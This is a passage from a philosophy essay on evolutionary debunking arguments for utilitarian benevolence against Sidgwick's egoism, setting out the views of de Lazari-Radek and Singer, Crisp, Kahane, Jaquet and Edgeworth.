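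6. *Benevolence therefore keeps its standing, and egoism loses it.* De Lazari-Radek and Singer regard an intuition as most reliable if it seems self-evident on careful reflection, if other careful thinkers reach it independently, and if nobody can plausibly explain it as the result of a process indifferent to truth. They think that benevolence passes all three tests and that egoism fails the last.

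Sidgwick's 1876 essay seems to rule this out, since he denied that the origin of a moral belief could tell us whether it is true. But he said this about the bare fact that our beliefs developed, "apart from any particular theory as to the *modus derivandi*" (how they developed). De Lazari-Radek and Singer offer such a theory, on which one belief arose because it was useful and the other through reasoning.

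### Would selection produce egoists?

One objection to the third step is that selection would not favour egoism either. Crisp (2016), in *Rossian Pluralism, Egoism, and Pleasure*, argues that it would favour something like concern for oneself and one's relatives. If our ancestors had cared only about their own well-being, he asks, why would they have gone through childbirth and the work of raising children? If Jones is a stranger, selection and egoism would both favour Bloggs keeping the medicine, while benevolence would favour giving it up. But if Jones is Bloggs's young son, and Bloggs happens not to love him, selection and benevolence would both favour giving up the medicine, and only egoism would favour keeping it.

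Singer and de Lazari-Radek (2016), in *Doing Our Best for Hedonistic Utilitarianism*, concede that egoism is not the principle that selection would favour. They recall the biologist J. B. S. Haldane's joke that he would not die for his brother but would die for two brothers or eight cousins. They note that two brothers would only make up for the loss of Haldane's genes, so a rule of spreading one's genes would demand the sacrifice only for three. An egoist who did not care for his brothers would die for none of them. But they argue that egoism is still much closer than benevolence to what selection favours. Serving one's own interest usually improves one's chances of having descendants, and most parents love their children, so self-interest and spreading one's genes rarely conflict. Making sacrifices for strangers usually reduces one's chances of having descendants.

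This shows that selection would make people *behave* more like egoists than like utilitarians, but it doesn't explain why people believe in egoism. Kahane (2014), in *Evolution and Impartiality*, distinguishes three beliefs. Evolution plausibly explains the belief that we have a reason to promote our own good, but utilitarians share that belief, since our own good is part of everyone's. It also plausibly explains the belief that we should give *priority* to ourselves and our families. It doesn't obviously explain the belief that we have a reason to promote *only* our own good. A complete egoist would probably have done badly in small communities where everybody knew everybody else, so evolution may even explain why most people reject egoism.

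Kahane is right about the target, but his correction may help de Lazari-Radek and Singer more than it hurts them. The claim that only one's own good matters was already the weakest part of Sidgwick's case for egoism, as Skelton showed. The case was tempting because of the thought that my own life concerns me in a special way, which is a kind of priority. If evolution undermines that priority, egoism has little support left.

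Crisp has another reply, which would protect any principle that seems self-evident. Suppose I believe that 7 + 5 = 12 only because my ancestors needed to share out food. Learning this would not shake my belief. Singer and de Lazari-Radek answer that the comparison undermines his reply. Ancestors who got their sums wrong would have gone hungry, so selection for useful arithmetic was also selection for true arithmetic, whereas false beliefs about value would have brought no such penalty.

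### Can anything else explain benevolence?

The fourth step fails if a process that doesn't track the truth could have produced the belief in benevolence. Crisp suggests that people may have extended the concern for others that selection gave them, just as an egoist extends his concern for himself. Singer and de Lazari-Radek answer that selection would produce concern for relatives, cooperative partners, and members of the groups of up to about 200 in which our ancestors lived, but not for outsiders. Even so, people may have extended that concern further through habit or sentiment, rather than because they saw that they should.

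Singer's own 1981 book suggests another possibility, that the members of the tribe he describes offered one another impartial reasons because nobody would accept selfish ones. People would then have a practical motive to speak impartially, and in time to believe what they said, whether or not impartial principles were true. Cofnas (2020), in *Evolutionary Explanations and the Debunking of Moral Beliefs*, proposes a "how-possibly" explanation of belief in universal benevolence, an account of how it could have arisen without anyone tracking a moral truth. Even a merely possible account matters, because de Lazari-Radek and Singer rely on there being no plausible one.

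Hooker (2016) objected in *Wrongness, Evolutionary Debunking, Public Rules* that if escaping an evolutionary explanation is a good sign, parts of ordinary morality have it too. Most people think that one should give a large benefit to an old, infertile relative before a small benefit to a young, fertile one, although the reverse would do more to spread one's genes. Singer and de Lazari-Radek reply that this judgement follows from benevolence, which requires giving the larger benefit. If Hooker added that the old relative should also come before a stranger who would gain even more, they would suspect that this belief came from upbringing, since we learn morality from parents and elders, who benefit if we favour our relatives. But if upbringing can discredit a belief, it may discredit benevolence too, since many people learned to love strangers from preachers and teachers, some of whom depended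 on strangers' generosity.

Hauskeller goes further and asks why lacking a direct evolutionary explanation should make a belief more credible. If the capacities that make up reason come together, and belief in benevolence is one of their by-products, then we can explain the belief without assuming it is true. A defender can reply that reason has proved reliable elsewhere. That is a good reply for mathematics, because bridges stand up and predictions come true. But nobody has a similar test for an ultimate principle of conduct, so we have to trust that reason works equally well there.

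### The badness of pain

Universal benevolence requires Bloggs to count Jones's good as much as his own, but it doesn't specify what Jones's good is. Without the further claim that pain is bad, it gives Bloggs no reason to hand over the medicine. Kahane says that the belief that pain is bad is among the easiest of our beliefs about value to explain by evolution. He quotes Street's example of a creature that enjoyed the feeling of its bones breaking and so would have left few descendants. He argues that if an evolutionary explanation removes our justification for favouring ourselves, it also removes our justification for thinking that pain is bad. If we find a way to defend the belief that pain is bad, people who favour themselves can use the same defence.

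He considers several replies. Denying that evolution explains our belief that pain is bad looks hopeless. It is especially hard for de Lazari-Radek and Singer, because a tendency to look after oneself would have been useless to creatures that had no idea what was good or bad for them, so selection must have produced the belief in egoism and the belief about pain together. They could say that careful reflection independently confirms that pain is bad, but Sidgwick thought it confirmed egoism too. They could say that we may rely on our firmest convictions, since we cannot show that perception or mathematics is reliable without already relying on them to some extent, but many people are just as firmly convinced that they may favour their own children. Or they could give up the idea that truths about value are independent of our attitudes. Evolution would then no longer undermine our belief about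 pain, but it would no longer undermine egoism either, and impartiality would be hard to defend on the basis of attitudes as partial as ours.

De Lazari-Radek and Singer had anticipated part of this. They said that if evolution explained every theory of well-being equally well, it would give us no reason to prefer one theory to another, and we would be left with whatever other reasons we had. Kahane thinks this misunderstands what debunking does. He imagines cult members who disagree about why their leader is great, then discover that they admire him only because they were brainwashed. They should not go back to arguing about his finest quality. Kahane adds that a debunking argument never shows that a belief is false, only that we lack justification for it, so egoism might still be true even if the argument against it succeeded completely.

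In "Evolution and Utilitarianism" (2018), François Jaquet defended de Lazari-Radek and Singer against Kahane. He rejected several other replies to Kahane and recommended combining an objective principle of impartiality with a subjective theory of well-being, such as the theory that getting what they want is good for people. On this view, Jones's pain is bad for him because he wants it to stop. Selection shaped what he wants, but there is no further fact about pain that it could have led him to miss.

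This proposal is an ingenious way out of the dilemma, and an egoist cannot use it to defend egoism, which is a claim about what people ought to do, not about what is good for them. But it conflicts with Sidgwick and Edgeworth's view that happiness is the only ultimate good. Singer and de Lazari-Radek defend that view too, so they could use the proposal to support their argument only by giving up their theory of value.

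It also makes a separate objection harder to answer. De Lazari-Radek and Singer rely on Sidgwick's claim that no individual's good is more important than any other's from the point of view of the universe. Davies points out that this would also be true if everyone's good had zero importance from that point of view. In that case, aiming at good generally would give Bloggs no reason to help Jones or himself. If Jones's recovery is good only because Jones wants it, someone has to explain why it should matter to anyone else.

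### Where the debate stands

By 2016 both sides had made some concessions. Singer and de Lazari-Radek called their argument "persuasive but not decisive", and reported that Parfit agreed. Parfit imagined that, after a shipwreck, you could save either your own life or the life of a stranger who would live somewhat longer. He thought you would have only a weak moral reason to save the stranger and a strong self-interested reason to save yourself. Singer and de Lazari-Radek replied that this describes the choice only from your side. The stranger has more years to lose, so the reason to save her is stronger from an impartial standpoint. If someone answers that your own life obviously matters more to you, they say that evolution gives us grounds to doubt that intuition.

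They also withdrew an earlier claim that any form of the dualism undermines morality. Crisp had described a version in which benevolence outweighs self-interest except when the agent would have to sacrifice a great deal to give trivial benefits to a great many people who are already much better off. They agreed that this version would leave morality almost intact, but asked why benevolence should be given so much more weight than self-interest.

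Crisp has since moved towards them. In *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason* (2025), which shares its title with their article, he still holds that evolution would select neither pure egoism nor pure impartiality, but he now has doubts about self-interest for other reasons. He imagines two planets, one whose inhabitants throw away happiness for no reason and one whose inhabitants give no special weight to their own happiness. He finds the first group's rationality easier to doubt. Egoism also depends on a self that lasts through time, and he has come to find it more plausible that there are only moments of experience. If so, we can still say that a world with more happiness is better, but it is harder to say whose happiness an egoist should pursue. Even so, he thinks that when equally competent philosophers disagree, each should suspend judgement about their own view.

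### Two arguments that need opposite facts

Edgeworth and the debunkers, de Lazari-Radek and Singer, both use evolution to defend impartial morality against egoism, but they rely on opposite assumptions. Edgeworth needs impartial concern to spread because it benefits the people who acquire it. De Lazari-Radek and Singer need the belief in impartial benevolence not to owe its existence to any such benefit, because otherwise a sceptic could explain it away as easily as they explain away egoism.

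Much of the evidence for one argument is therefore evidence against the other. In Alger and Weibull's model, selection holds the coefficient of sympathy at the level of assortativity, which is far below 1 among strangers. This counts against Edgeworth's forecast and supports the claim that selection doesn't produce impartial people. If a trading nation grew rich by treating foreigners as well as its own citizens, and other nations copied it, that would partly support Edgeworth. But a debunker could then say that people believe in impartiality because it made earlier generations rich.

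Edgeworth's argument only partly conflicts with the debunkers', because he was explaining a desire and they were explaining a belief. Merchants learned arithmetic because it was profitable, but that casts no doubt on arithmetic, since people can check the sums without considering profit. Similarly, a few people might have worked out by reasoning that everyone's happiness counts equally, and many others might have adopted the idea later because it served their interests. De Lazari-Radek and Singer would then give Bloggs a reason to believe that Jones's pain matters as much as his own. Edgeworth would give him a motive to act on that belief, which he might need if he accepted it but still wanted to keep the bottle.

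On this combined view, however, most people would accept impartiality because of its success, so their agreement would not be evidence that it was true. De Lazari-Radek and Singer's test of independent agreement would have to rely on people who reached the principle when it was not in their interest. The two philosophers cite leading thinkers in Judaism, Christianity, Confucianism, Hinduism and Buddhism. Crisp replies that these traditions mostly base kindness on people's roles and on reciprocity, and that this is far from counting everyone's happiness equally.
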